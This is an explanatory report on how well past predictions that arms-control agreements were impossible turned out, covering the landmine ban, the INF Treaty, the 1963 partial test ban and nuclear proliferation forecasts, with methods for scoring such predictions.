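# Predictions that international technology agreements were impossible, and how they turned out

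## What counts as a prediction that an agreement was impossible?

How often have informed people been right when they said that governments would never agree to ban or limit a dangerous technology? Governments have negotiated such limits for more than a century, on poison gas, nuclear weapons, landmines and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Before many of these negotiations, a diplomat, scientist or general argued that the talks would fail. Some turned out to be wrong within a few years, and others were right. People now make the same kind of prediction about artificial intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) describes sceptics who argue that a general-purpose technology with civilian origins will be exceptionally hard to control.

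In this report, an impossibility prediction is a statement, made before the outcome was known, that states would not or could not agree on a given control. Such controls can deny others access to a technology, forbid everyone to make it, cap the number each state may own, or restrict only its use in war. A person can think abolition hopeless and a cap quite likely, so it helps to know which control an old prediction was about. It also helps to know what "agree" meant in the prediction, because states agree in stages.

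### How states make an agreement

After negotiators draft a treaty, their governments adopt it, which the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* defines as the formal act that fixes the treaty's form and content. Under the default rules in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), every state that took part in the drafting must consent, except at an international conference, where two-thirds of the states present and voting are enough unless the same majority picks another rule. Where every state must consent, one determined opponent can block a text that would pass easily at a conference, so a sceptic can be right about one forum and wrong about another.

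Signature comes next. If the treaty requires ratification, a signature only expresses a state's willingness to continue the process, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. The state must still refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. It consents to be bound when it ratifies. Between signing and ratifying, a government has time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws, and a treaty can stall at this stage.

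Finally, the treaty enters into force, usually once a fixed number of states have consented. Some treaties add a condition, for instance that these must include a certain category of states, and a few governments can then delay a finished treaty for years. States adopted the Vienna Convention itself in May 1969, but it did not enter into force until January 1980. A companion convention of 1986, on treaties with international organisations, was still not in force when the UN published its guide in 1999.

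A treaty in force binds only its parties, which must carry it out in good faith and may leave or suspend it only as its terms or the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allow. Some agreements are not treaties. Governments often call an agreement a "declaration" to show that they are stating aspirations without binding themselves, as they did at Rio in 1992. Scharre and Lamberth also count tacit restraint as a form of agreement, where rivals hold back without writing anything down.

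### What verification is

Verification is how the parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. A panel of experts from sixteen governments, including the United States, Russia and China, described how it works in *Verification in all its aspects* (2008), a report from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. Parties can collect information from satellites, flights over one another's territory, remote cameras at sensitive sites, and inspectors who take samples on the spot, and then analyse it. Some treaties also allow inspections of places that a state never declared. The aim is to detect violations early enough for the other parties to respond, and thereby to deter them.

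The panel acknowledged that some violations may escape detection, especially where the items have both civilian and military uses, and that inspectors may be unable to confirm that an activity they find is illicit. Scharre and Lamberth add a political difficulty, since the openness that would reassure a rival can also expose weak points in a country's own forces. But the panel did not treat verification as a condition for every agreement. It suggested that states that cannot verify with confidence may still wish to go ahead by other means. Predicting that an agreement could not be verified is therefore different from predicting that no state would sign it, although sceptics often treat the two as the same claim.

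### Five things "impossible" can mean

A person who calls an agreement impossible may be making any of five claims, and different evidence refutes each one.

| The claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| No text will be agreed | States adopt a text |
| The main holders will stay out | The states with most of the technology join |
| It cannot be verified | The parties can detect violations that matter |
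| It will be broken | Members largely keep to the rules |
| It will not last | The agreement is still standing at a stated date |

The treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines shows that whether a prediction was right can depend on what exactly it called impossible. *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (Global Rift, 2026) recounts that 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa on 3 and 4 December 1997, so a prediction that no text would ever be agreed would have been plainly wrong. The treaty entered into force in 1999. But the United States, Russia and China have never joined, so a prediction that the great military powers would stay out would have been right. The record also supports doubts about verification, since the treaty's routine check is an annual report that each member writes about itself.

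It is harder to judge whether members have kept to the treaty. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), mines and explosive remnants of war caused at least 6,929 casualties in 2025, the highest annual total since 2020, and new use, production and acquisition of mines contributed to the total. That figure does not measure violations, because it includes casualties from other leftover explosives, and states outside the treaty do not violate it by laying mines. Ukraine's conduct is closer to a breach. Its government says it has "suspended" the treaty for the duration of the war, but Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this.

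Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have all left the mine ban treaty, Poland most recently, in February 2026. They are five of more than 160 members, but they feel threatened by Russia, and a sceptic who doubted that the ban would last would have expected it to fail among such states. The treaty has not collapsed, however, and work of the kind it requires continues. The mine-clearance charity MAG, in *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), reports that 115,000 anti-personnel mines were destroyed in 2025. A single verdict on whether the ban's sceptics were right would have to ignore some of this evidence.

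### How to score a prediction

Scoring a prediction fairly takes five pieces of information: who made it, when, in what words, with what deadline (if any), and what happened. The last of these needs five separate answers, one for each level of outcome:

1. Did states adopt a text?
2. Did it enter into force?
3. Did the states that matter most join?
4. Have the members largely obeyed it?
5. Is it still standing today?

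The levels do not match the five claims exactly. Some treaties are adopted but never enter into force, though few sceptics predict this outcome. In such cases, someone who predicted that no text would be agreed was literally wrong but close to right in substance. Verification has no level of its own, but it affects the fourth, because there is little evidence that members comply when nobody can check.

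Scharre and Lamberth use a single test: arms control succeeds if it restrains what states do and fails if it restrains nobody. That is probably the right test for deciding whether to pursue a treaty, but it is too coarse for judging predictions. Someone who predicted that there would be no treaty was wrong the day states adopted one, however little it changed afterwards. Two of Scharre and Lamberth's observations still apply here. Almost all agreements have some violations, including the bans on chemical and biological weapons, so a single violation does not settle the fourth question. Some agreements also work for a time and then collapse when technology or politics changes, so the fifth question needs a date.

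The exact wording of a prediction matters because old forecasts are often too vague to score. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at a grant-making foundation, had this problem when he tried to find out how accurate long-range forecasts had been. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he contrasts a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, which is easy to check and was wrong (the level was about 370), with a 1964 forecast that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, which depends on what counts as reliable. "The great powers will never accept real limits" is also hard to score, because both "accept" and "real" are vague. Muehlhauser allows that a vague forecast can still be scored if every reasonable reading of it gives the same answer. If the readings disagree, the result should be recorded as "unclear".

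He found two further problems that apply fully to treaties. Forecasters seldom state how confident they are, so a tentative guess can read the same as a firm prediction. Most arguments about forecasting also rest on selected examples, with believers listing the forecasts that now look prescient and doubters listing the blunders. A confident "never" that a treaty later disproved makes a good story, but few people look for the ones that held, because nothing happened to draw attention to them. Any collection of failed impossibility predictions is therefore likely to make the optimists look more reliable than they were, unless someone searches as hard for sceptics who were right.

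### Dated and recalled predictions

Dated predictions survive in a document written before the outcome, such as a memorandum, speech or newspaper column. Recalled predictions are known only because someone reported them afterwards, typically a negotiator who remembers that everybody had called the treaty hopeless, so they are much weaker evidence.

The classic reason for distrusting remembered predictions comes from a study of President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, the psychologists Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked Israeli students before a visit to estimate the probability of each of fifteen possible results, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. After the visit, they asked the same students, without warning, to recall their original estimates and then to say which events had happened. About three-quarters of the students tended to remember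 giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67 percent after two weeks and 84 percent after three to six months. The distortion was weaker for events that had not happened, and could have been due to chance.

Many of the experts whose political forecasts Philip Tetlock collected for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) later claimed to have given the actual outcome better odds than they had. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence found the same habit among intelligence analysts, who rarely appear, or allow themselves to appear, very surprised.

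Hindsight bias alone would make recalled predictions understate past scepticism, because people who had thought a treaty impossible would remember having half expected it. But there is some evidence of the opposite effect. *I could never have expected it to happen* (Mazursky and Ofir, 1990) reports three experiments in which people's recall shifted after a real surprise towards "I did not expect this to happen." Mark and Mellor rejected that interpretation in *We don't expect it happened*, partly because the supposed reversal appeared in ratings of a product's quality. The evidence for hindsight bias itself is also mixed. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) reproduced it for people's memory of their own estimates, but FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one successful and two failed replications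 of a related experiment that Fischhoff published in 1975.

None of these experiments tested diplomats remembering what *other* people said, which is the usual form of a recalled prediction about a treaty. Diplomats have a fairly obvious motive to exaggerate other people's doubts, because an agreement seems a greater achievement if it was thought unlikely. But the size of the distortion is unknown and even its direction is uncertain, so a recalled prediction can illustrate a case but should not be the main evidence for it. A prediction in a dated document does not have this problem, because faulty memory cannot change what was written at the time.

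### Why "never" is an awkward thing to score

A prediction that states will never reach an agreement can be proved wrong but not right. If a minister said in 1960 that states would never ban a certain weapon, a ban in 1985 would prove him wrong, but the lack of one by 2026 would not prove him right, because states could still ban it in 2027. A prediction that they would not ban it before 1990 can be proved right or wrong, so the record should include any deadline.

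An agreement can prove a prediction of "never" wrong, but no event can prove it right. A list of only the settled predictions of this kind would therefore consist entirely of errors, however good the forecasters were. The list must also include predictions that still stand, with the number of years each has held. Predictions that an existing treaty "will not last" have the opposite problem. The treaty's collapse confirms them, but its survival never quite refutes them unless they include a deadline.

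### Base rate, reference class and calibration

Drawing a general judgement from single cases requires three terms from the study of forecasting, which one invented example can illustrate. An official has to estimate whether states will ban an industrial solvent by treaty within ten years. She finds twenty earlier proposals to ban an industrial chemical, five of which led to a treaty in force within ten years.

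The *base rate* is how often an outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases. Here it is five in twenty, or 25 percent. Muehlhauser notes that it is often best to start a forecast from the base rate and then adjust it.

The *reference class* is the set of past cases chosen as comparable. A forecaster's colleague objects that only a few companies make this solvent, so only proposals covering products with few makers should count. Of the eight such proposals, four succeeded, so his base rate is 50 percent. He and the forecaster have both done the arithmetic correctly, but they disagree about which cases resemble the present one, a question no formula can settle.

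*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often events happen. Events given a 10 percent chance should occur about one time in ten. If the official gives a 25 percent chance to each of forty proposed bans over her career and ten of them come about, she is well calibrated. A rival who calls all forty impossible has in effect given each a probability of zero. He is badly calibrated, even though he is right about thirty of them.

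## What did experts say about US–Soviet nuclear agreements?

In November 1981, President Ronald Reagan offered to cancel a planned deployment of American nuclear missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped all its missiles of the same kind. Many officials and journalists thought Moscow would never agree, and some wrote so at the time. Moscow agreed six years later. It also let American inspectors watch its missile bases and factories, which people who followed the talks had thought even less likely.

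### The zero option

The missiles in question could hit Western Europe from Soviet territory but could not reach the mainland United States. *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (Bohlen, Burns et al., 2012) traces the dispute to the mid-1970s, when the Soviet Union started to replace its old missiles with the SS-20, which was mobile, carried three accurate warheads and had a range of 5,000 kilometres. General William Burns, who co-wrote the paper, had been on the American negotiating team. In December 1979, NATO responded with a plan for the United States to prepare to base 572 new missiles in five European countries while negotiating with Moscow to limit such weapons on both sides. Of the new missiles, 108 would be Pershing II ballistic missiles and the rest slower cruise missiles.

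In *Arms Reduction and Nuclear Weapons*, a speech to the National Press Club in Washington, Reagan (1981) offered to give up all 572 planned American missiles if Moscow dismantled every SS-20 and its older missiles too. People called this the zero option because neither side would keep any of these missiles. The trade was lopsided because the Soviet missiles were already in place, while the American ones were still in development and huge protests in Europe might keep them out.

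Eight days before the speech, the head of the CIA's arms control staff briefed the agency's director for a White House meeting on the subject. His memo, *National Security Council Meeting on TNF Scheduled for 12 November* (1981), reported a general consensus that "no conceivable" agreement on these missiles was both negotiable with the Soviets and in the American interest. It therefore gave the talks two political aims, keeping European governments behind the deployment and convincing the public that worthwhile agreements were impossible because of Soviet "intransigence".

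Secretary of State Alexander Haig objected that the zero option was "not negotiable" and would look like propaganda. The quotation comes from historian Lawrence Wittner's *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, an extract from a 2003 book. Documents from the time confirm Haig's position but not his exact words. The CIA memo records that his department wanted room to settle for equal ceilings above zero, and *Time* magazine reported in early 1983 that he had argued for letting Moscow keep a smaller force.

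By then the talks had run for more than a year without result, and Time called the offer "simply nonnegotiable". It wrote that there was "no way" Moscow would dismantle every SS-20 in exchange for missiles that the United States had not deployed and might never be able to. The Kremlin had spent billions of roubles on the SS-20, and Soviet generals hated to scrap even outdated weapons under a deal with their main adversary. Yuri Andropov, the new Soviet leader, had rejected the proposal in November 1982, saying "We are not naive people."

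British officials had similar doubts but kept them private. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher told Parliament in December 1981 that she "warmly" welcomed the offer, according to Hansard (1981), the official record. In *"The Most Staunch and Dependable of the Allies"?*, a study of British government archives, Barton found that by autumn 1982 her foreign and defence ministries doubted that zero was achievable or desirable. They had been looking into fallback positions since the summer.

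Thomas Graham, another member of the American team, recalled in a 2001 interview that people had seen the proposal as "impossible and ridiculous". The interview was published by ADST, an oral-history archive of American diplomacy. Graham wrongly placed the offer in a speech that Reagan gave at his old college in 1982, but the documents from 1981 to 1983 support his main point.

### Officials who hoped for a refusal

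Some of the people who expected Moscow to reject a deal hoped it would. In early November 1981 the national security adviser, Richard Allen (1981), in *National Security Planning Group Meeting*, circulated an October memo by an unnamed official who argued for the zero option. The official wrote that a long stalemate caused by a Soviet refusal would do the most to get the new missiles into Europe. He also argued that a total ban would be easier to check than a ceiling, because any missile found would be a violation, and he thought the proposal morally and militarily right.

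Participants later described the motive more bluntly. Wittner quotes Graham calling the offer "a formula for stalemate", and Douglas MacEachin, a senior CIA official, saying that some of its designers believed it "would not get a yes". A Boston Review essay quotes Thatcher's recollection that she had gone along with it "in the hope that the Soviets would never accept", but notes that other members of the administration denied having designed the offer to fail. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who had championed the zero option, remembered that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger at first opposed it because "he was afraid that the Soviets would accept it".

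Reagan seems to have made the proposal sincerely. Bohlen and colleagues say that he liked its simplicity and overruled the officials who turned against it once Moscow had accepted. By then the United States could hardly have backed out. George Shultz, who had replaced Haig, recalled thinking that a reversal would be "political dynamite".

Soviet officials used the same tactic a few years later. In January 1986 the new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. According to the National Security Archive (2016), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, the men who drafted the plan saw almost no chance that the United States would accept it and expected it to succeed as propaganda. Several of Reagan's advisers dismissed it as propaganda. The two countries never agreed to abolish nuclear weapons, but the plan's first stage included removing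 medium-range missiles from Europe, and Reagan took up that part in his reply.

### Why a treaty came within reach after 1985

The talks opened in Geneva in November 1981 and made almost no progress for two years. In mid-1982 the chief American negotiator, Paul Nitze, proposed a compromise to his Soviet counterpart during a walk in the woods, without authority from Washington. Each side would keep 75 launchers in Europe, and the United States would give up the Pershing II. The Pentagon opposed the idea and Moscow did not take it up. In 1983 the Americans suggested equal ceilings above zero, again without success. The Soviet delegation walked out that November, as the first Pershing IIs arrived in West Germany.

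The talks resumed in March 1985, the month Gorbachev came to power, and over the next two and a half years he gave up one Soviet demand after another. In October 1985 he stopped asking for compensation for British and French nuclear weapons. A year later, at a summit with Reagan in Reykjavik, he offered to remove all medium-range missiles from Europe while keeping some in Asia. In February 1987 he agreed to settle the missile question separately from his dispute with Reagan over American missile defences. In July he gave up the missiles in Asia too.

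Historians and former officials disagree about why. Bohlen and colleagues give Gorbachev much of the credit, because he wanted calmer relations abroad so that he could reform the Soviet economy. They think the talks could plausibly have gone quite differently if Andropov or his successor, Konstantin Chernenko, had stayed in power longer.

They also doubt that Gorbachev would have gone so far if the American missiles had not arrived. Until late 1983, there was a good chance that European protesters would stop the deployment without any Soviet concessions, so Moscow had little reason to offer them. Afterwards it faced the Pershing II, which Soviet leaders may have believed could reach Moscow. In his memoirs, quoted in *The INF Treaty of 1987* (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, 2021), Gorbachev wrote that the treaty had removed "a pistol held to our head". This seems at odds with the Boston Review's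 report that he and two other Soviet officials denied being overawed by American military might.

The Boston Review essay credits the peace movement instead, with some striking evidence. On the night of Reagan's speech, a State Department official told a leading campaigner that the administration had taken the idea from the protesters' banners. According to notes of a Soviet leadership meeting in February 1987, Gorbachev explained his concession on missile defence as a "response to the state of public opinion around the world". But the European protests weakened once the missiles had arrived, well before Moscow made its main concessions. If the protesters had stopped the deployment, Moscow would also have had less reason to give up the SS-20.

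The timing suggests that no single explanation is enough. The American missiles had been in Europe for well over a year before Gorbachev took over, and during that time Moscow returned to the talks but gave up none of its main demands. Yet Gorbachev would have had much less to gain from scrapping the SS-20 if there had been no Pershing IIs to remove in return. The protests best explain why Washington made such a sweeping offer and why it could not later withdraw it. Nobody in 1981 could have known who would be running the Soviet Union in 1985, but NATO had already scheduled the deployment, and the October memo took it into account. Its author wrote that Moscow would not trade real missiles for "paper airplanes" and would dismantle them only if it genuinely feared that the American ones were coming.

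### How the treaty and the predictions score

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988. It went further than the original offer by banning all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of these missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American.

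The treaty therefore passes the first three tests easily: states adopted it, it entered into force, and the two main holders joined. China, India, Iran and several other countries with such missiles stayed out, which both Moscow and Washington later complained about. The members destroyed what they had promised to, so the treaty also does well on compliance for roughly its first 25 years. From 2014, however, the United States publicly accused Russia of developing a new missile that the treaty prohibited, and NATO eventually said that Russia had most plausibly violated the treaty. President Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would withdraw, and the treaty fails the last test because it ended on 2 August 2019, after 31 years in force.

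None of the predictions came with a deadline.

| Prediction | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No deal is both negotiable and in the US interest (CIA, November 1981) | Dated | Wrong |
| European allies will not accept the missiles (Perle's view, as reported by the CIA, November 1981) | Dated | Wrong |
| Moscow will scrap its missiles only if it fears the American ones (memo circulated by Allen, 1981) | Dated | Probably right |
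| Moscow will not scrap every SS-20 in return for undeployed missiles (Time, early 1983) | Dated | Right as worded, wrong about zero |
| The zero option is "not negotiable" (Haig, quoted by Wittner) | Words from a later history, position dated | Wrong by 1987 |
| The Soviets will never accept anything close to zero (Graham, in ADST) | Recalled | Illustration only |

People can disagree about what is in a country's interest, but the CIA memo included a standard for judging its prediction. Its author wrote that if the Soviets accepted zero on both sides, the United States would be better off militarily than before the SS-20 existed. In the treaty, the Soviets accepted zero on both sides.

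Time magazine's prediction is harder to score. It said that Moscow would not give up real missiles for imaginary ones, which was correct, because the American missiles were real by the time of the 1987 agreement. But a reader in 1983 would have wrongly concluded that eliminating the missiles was hopeless. The sceptics were also right at first. Bohlen and colleagues, writing with hindsight, still judge that a treaty was not "doable" between 1981 and 1983, and a prediction of no treaty before 1985 would have been correct.

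### Would Moscow ever admit inspectors?

Reagan's administration also insisted that any new agreement allow inspectors on the ground. Until then, the two countries had relied mainly on satellites and listening posts, which could count missile silos and submarines but could not easily count small mobile missiles. *U.S. Tells Soviet Any Arms Pacts Must Include On-Site Verification* (Gelb, 1981), in the New York Times, reported that Moscow had previously opposed such demands as an intrusion and a pretext for spying. Graham remembered that people thought the demand "unattainable", and Bohlen and colleagues write that "many thought" the same of the inspections that followed.

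Statements from the time are more cautious. In February 1985, when Moscow agreed to inspections of civilian nuclear plants, the columnist James Kilpatrick welcomed the news on the American radio programme Agronsky & Company, but said it was "a long step" from a power station to nuclear arms (*Arms Control/On-Site Inspection*, 1985). That April, the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Drum-Beating Sounds Hollow* questioned whether a hint that Americans might visit a disputed Siberian radar station was genuine. Around the end of the year, Time wrote that the Soviets had "steadfastly refused" for 25 years to let foreigners inspect their most sensitive military sites. Richard Shearer, a US Air Force colonel, even suggested that the United States admit Soviet inspectors without asking for the same in return. All of them treated Soviet resistance as deep and long-standing, but none said that the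 Soviets would never accept inspections.

Before 1985, the Soviets had also been more open to inspections than people tended to say. The host of the radio programme said the Soviets had never accepted on-site inspection of anything. But Gelb had reported four years earlier that a treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, which both countries had signed but not ratified, gave observers access to the sites. And in 1962 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was willing to accept two or three inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests.

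Soviet policy on inspections changed quickly. On 5 December 1985, Gorbachev wrote to Reagan that American inspectors could come to resolve questions about cheating if the United States joined a halt to nuclear testing. In September 1986, at a conference in Stockholm, the Soviet Union and 34 other states agreed to let one another inspect military activities in Europe on the ground, with no right to refuse. That agreement covered troops and exercises, not nuclear weapons. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors checked each side's declared stocks at the outset, watched the missiles being destroyed and returned to sites at short notice. They also kept a permanent watch on the gates of missile factories in Votkinsk, Russia, and Magna, Utah.

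As Soviet objections faded, Americans began to have doubts of their own. *Arms-Pact Verification Poses Dilemma for U.S.* (1987), in the Los Angeles Times, reported that in March 1987 the United States had proposed a plan that would have sent about 200 Soviet inspectors to between six and fourteen American facilities, and that the Soviets were "threatening to say yes". Shultz admitted that verification was easy to talk about, "but when it comes home to roost, it is a different matter". Pete Wilson, a senator from California, which had many defence plants, foresaw "one hellish problem", though he thought it could be solved. Others were more relaxed, including Perle, who said that the United States, as the more open society, had more to learn from the exchange, and that nobody was going to hand the visitors blueprints.

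American reservations about inspections affected the bargaining. Some Americans had talked of inspections "anywhere, any time", but Bohlen and colleagues recall that the United States then ran into its own legal and political limits on what it could let foreigners see. The Americans had good reason to watch the Soviet plant at Votkinsk, which made similar parts for the banned SS-20 and for a long-range missile that remained legal. There was no comparable problem at Magna, but the Soviets wanted equal treatment for the sake of appearances, so they insisted on a matching presence in the United States and got it.

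A few doubts remained after the treaty was signed. In January 1988 the Los Angeles Times, in *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, asked whether the Soviets would really let in inspectors who arrived at short notice to check on a suspicion. Bohlen and colleagues report that the agencies on both sides carried out the inspections effectively until the inspections ended on schedule in 2001. Inspections of long-range weapons continued under later treaties, the last of which, New START, has since expired. Soviet acceptance of inspectors therefore passes all five tests except the last. The prediction that the Soviets would never accept inspectors is harder to score, because the unqualified "never" comes from people who were looking back.

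### The partial test ban of 1963

Inspections had already been the main obstacle a generation earlier, when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to ban nuclear tests. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) traces the talks through declassified American documents. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, the equivalent of a thousand tonnes of TNT. Underground tests were harder to detect. The network would catch 90 percent of those above five kilotons, but small ones can look like earthquakes on a seismometer. The Americans wanted to send inspectors to the site of any suspicious tremor, which the Soviets suspected was a pretext for spying.

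The two sides then negotiated for years over how many inspections to allow. The Americans first asked for about 20 a year, then came down to between eight and ten, and President John F. Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. The Soviets usually offered three, withdrew the offer in late 1961, and returned to two or three at the end of 1962. The two sides ended only a few inspections a year apart, but neither would close the gap. Khrushchev explained in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

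Burr and Montford's history contains many arguments that a test ban would be a mistake, but few forecasts that there would not be one. The physicist Edward Teller argued that the possibility of secret underground tests made a complete ban unworkable. In April 1963 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff insisted that the United States needed to keep testing "in all environments" to stay ahead. Neither was a prediction of what governments would do. One dated forecast can be checked, although it concerned China, which was outside the talks. In October 1962 Ray Cline, a senior CIA analyst, wrote that China would press on with its nuclear weapons programme and that Moscow was unlikely to gain the leverage to stop it. He was right, and China tested its first bomb two years later.

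A forecaster in early 1963 would still have had good reason for pessimism. Talks on a complete test ban were stuck on inspections, and until late spring Khrushchev rejected "out of hand" the obvious alternative, a ban on all but underground tests, which the United States had suggested in 1959, 1961 and 1962. He changed his mind after secret messages between the leaders and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy in June. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a partial test ban treaty on 5 August.

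The Nuclear Museum notes that the three powers never agreed on a system of verification. They no longer needed one, because they had left underground tests out of the ban, and only those seemed to require visits to Soviet territory. Each country could use its own instruments to detect explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Anyone who had said that Moscow would not admit enough inspectors for a complete ban was right, but it was a mistake to conclude that there would be no treaty, since the three powers had agreed on a partial ban by August.

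The partial ban does well on most of the five tests. States adopted it, it entered into force within months and it is still in force. The three countries that had done nearly all the testing joined, and the two superpowers stopped exploding bombs in the atmosphere, which Burr and Montford call a significant success for public health. But France and China refused to join and went on testing above ground for years. Allowing underground tests made the treaty possible but also limited what it could achieve, since the superpowers moved their testing underground and kept developing new weapons. States did not adopt a comprehensive ban until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

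## Was the spread of nuclear weapons expected to be unstoppable?

While diplomats argued over inspections for a test ban, American officials were trying to estimate how many countries would soon have nuclear weapons. Many people who studied the question expected the number to keep rising whatever governments did, which implied that no agreement would stop the spread.

The best-known forecast, made by President Kennedy, was conditional on failing to reach a test ban. On 21 March 1963 a reporter asked him whether he still had any hope of one. He answered that his hopes were "somewhat dimmed" but that he would keep trying because he feared the alternative. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had nuclear weapons at the time, but he said that "unless we are successful" there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy 1963, *The President's News Conference*).

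Six countries actually had nuclear weapons in 1970, and seven had them in 1975. China tested its first bomb in 1964, Israel secretly built one in about 1967, and India tested what it called a peaceful device in 1974. Pakistan and North Korea followed, bringing the total to nine by 2023, when Carl Robichaud, who co-leads a philanthropic programme on nuclear weapons, wrote about the subject in Asterisk magazine.

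Kennedy's forecast looks badly wrong only when it is quoted without his condition, as it often is. Robichaud gives the figure as 15 to 25 countries, as does *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009), a survey of sixty years of nuclear forecasts for the Brookings Institution. That range comes from a later remark in the same answer, and neither source mentions "unless we are successful". The talks partly succeeded. On 12 September, Kennedy told reporters that more than 90 governments had signed the partial test ban. But the ban allowed underground tests, and India later tested its device underground. Since it is debatable whether the condition was met, the forecast is fairly scored as "unclear".

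### How many countries would get the bomb?

A month earlier, Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had sent him a memo that, according to Yusuf, named eight countries that might acquire nuclear weapons within a decade: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. Many more might follow, because the cost of a bomb could fall to between a half and a fifth of what it was then. Four of the eight eventually built nuclear weapons, but only China and Israel had done so by 1973.

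American intelligence agencies were much calmer. In June 1963, three months after Kennedy's news conference, they concluded in the Wilson Center's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963), a declassified estimate, that there would be no "widespread proliferation" over the next ten years. They repeated this in October 1964, days after China's first test, and named India as the only new country likely to develop the bomb, according to the Wilson Center. "Widespread" is vague, but the agencies were right, because two new nuclear powers in ten years is not widespread proliferation on any reasonable reading.

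All the forecasts below are dated predictions. The wording of the 1957 estimate comes from the National Security Archive's *National Intelligence Estimates of the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* (2005).

| Forecast | What it said | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence, June 1957 | An "increasing number" of countries will get the bomb within ten years | France, China and Israel did |
| McNamara, February 1963 | Eight more countries may have it within ten years | Two did |
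| Kennedy, March 1963 | 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975, unless the test-ban talks succeed | Six and seven, after a partial test ban |
| US intelligence, June 1963 | No widespread proliferation within ten years | Two new nuclear powers |
| Leonard Beaton, British analyst, 1966 | As many as 32 potential nuclear powers by 1995 | About eight |
| CIA, December 1975 | Ten more countries have the potential and the incentive | Pakistan and South Africa built bombs |

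Forecasters named too many countries overall, but several governments that were determined to have the bomb got it sooner than expected. Five days before the first Soviet test in August 1949, American analysts thought mid-1953 was the most probable date. In 1957 they thought China was more than ten years from testing a bomb, but it tested one seven years later. In December 1964 the CIA wrote that Israel had probably decided not to build nuclear weapons.

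### Why the forecasts ran high

Yusuf found that forecasts of nuclear proliferation were mostly too pessimistic, and that independent experts were generally more pessimistic than intelligence agencies. If every country that forecasters once considered a leading suspect had built the bomb, there would have been at least 19 nuclear powers by 2009. Every country that did build one had appeared on a list of suspects beforehand, but most of the countries listed never started a weapons programme.

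His main explanation is that forecasters confused being able to build nuclear weapons with wanting to. In 1960 Denis Healey, a future British defence minister, wrote that "no country has resisted the temptation to make its own atomic weapons" once it was able to. That was doubtful even then, because Canada had been able to build a bomb since 1957 and was hostile to the idea, as the British writers Leonard Beaton and John Maddox judged in 1962. They listed ten countries that could build a bomb or soon would be able to, and described eight of them as not inclined to do so. Only two of those eight, India and Israel, later built bombs.

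Some of the alarming numbers counted countries that could build nuclear weapons, not countries that were expected to. In 1960 the National Planning Association, an American research group, used measures of industry and technology to identify twelve countries that could produce a few plutonium weapons within five years. The list may have been roughly right about which countries had the means, but it was a poor guide to which of them would build weapons.

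Beaton changed his mind after China's test, and by 1966 he described a world of 32 potential nuclear powers, though he allowed that arms control might prevent it. Yusuf found that pessimism also jumped after India's test in 1974 and after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's black market in nuclear technology was exposed in 2003. In 1966 American intelligence considered only India likely to build a bomb in the next several years. A year after India's test, the CIA listed ten more candidates.

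Yusuf based his survey on a reading of mostly American literature, not on a statistical test, so "more pessimistic" is his own judgement. He also overstates his case when he says that no forecast disputed that the spread was inevitable. The agencies' 1963 and 1964 estimates expected more nuclear powers but explicitly rejected the idea of a wave of them.

### Forecasts made in 1988 and 1997

A much smaller study, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, does have numbers. It scored forecasts that Philip Tetlock had collected as a sideline to his earlier book on expert judgement. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Four of the first group and eleven of the second specialised in nuclear weapons or their spread, and the rest were highly educated generalists.

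Each group considered 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries. The forecasters gave the probability that each would officially declare itself a nuclear power, backed by at least one verifiable test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. By the last deadline, in 2022, India and Pakistan (both in 1998) and North Korea (in 2006) had met this standard.

The researchers used the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. An 80 percent forecast for an event that never happens scores 0.64, and a 50 percent forecast always scores 0.25. The specialists averaged 0.03 and the generalists 0.06. Predicting "no change" every time would have scored 0.08.

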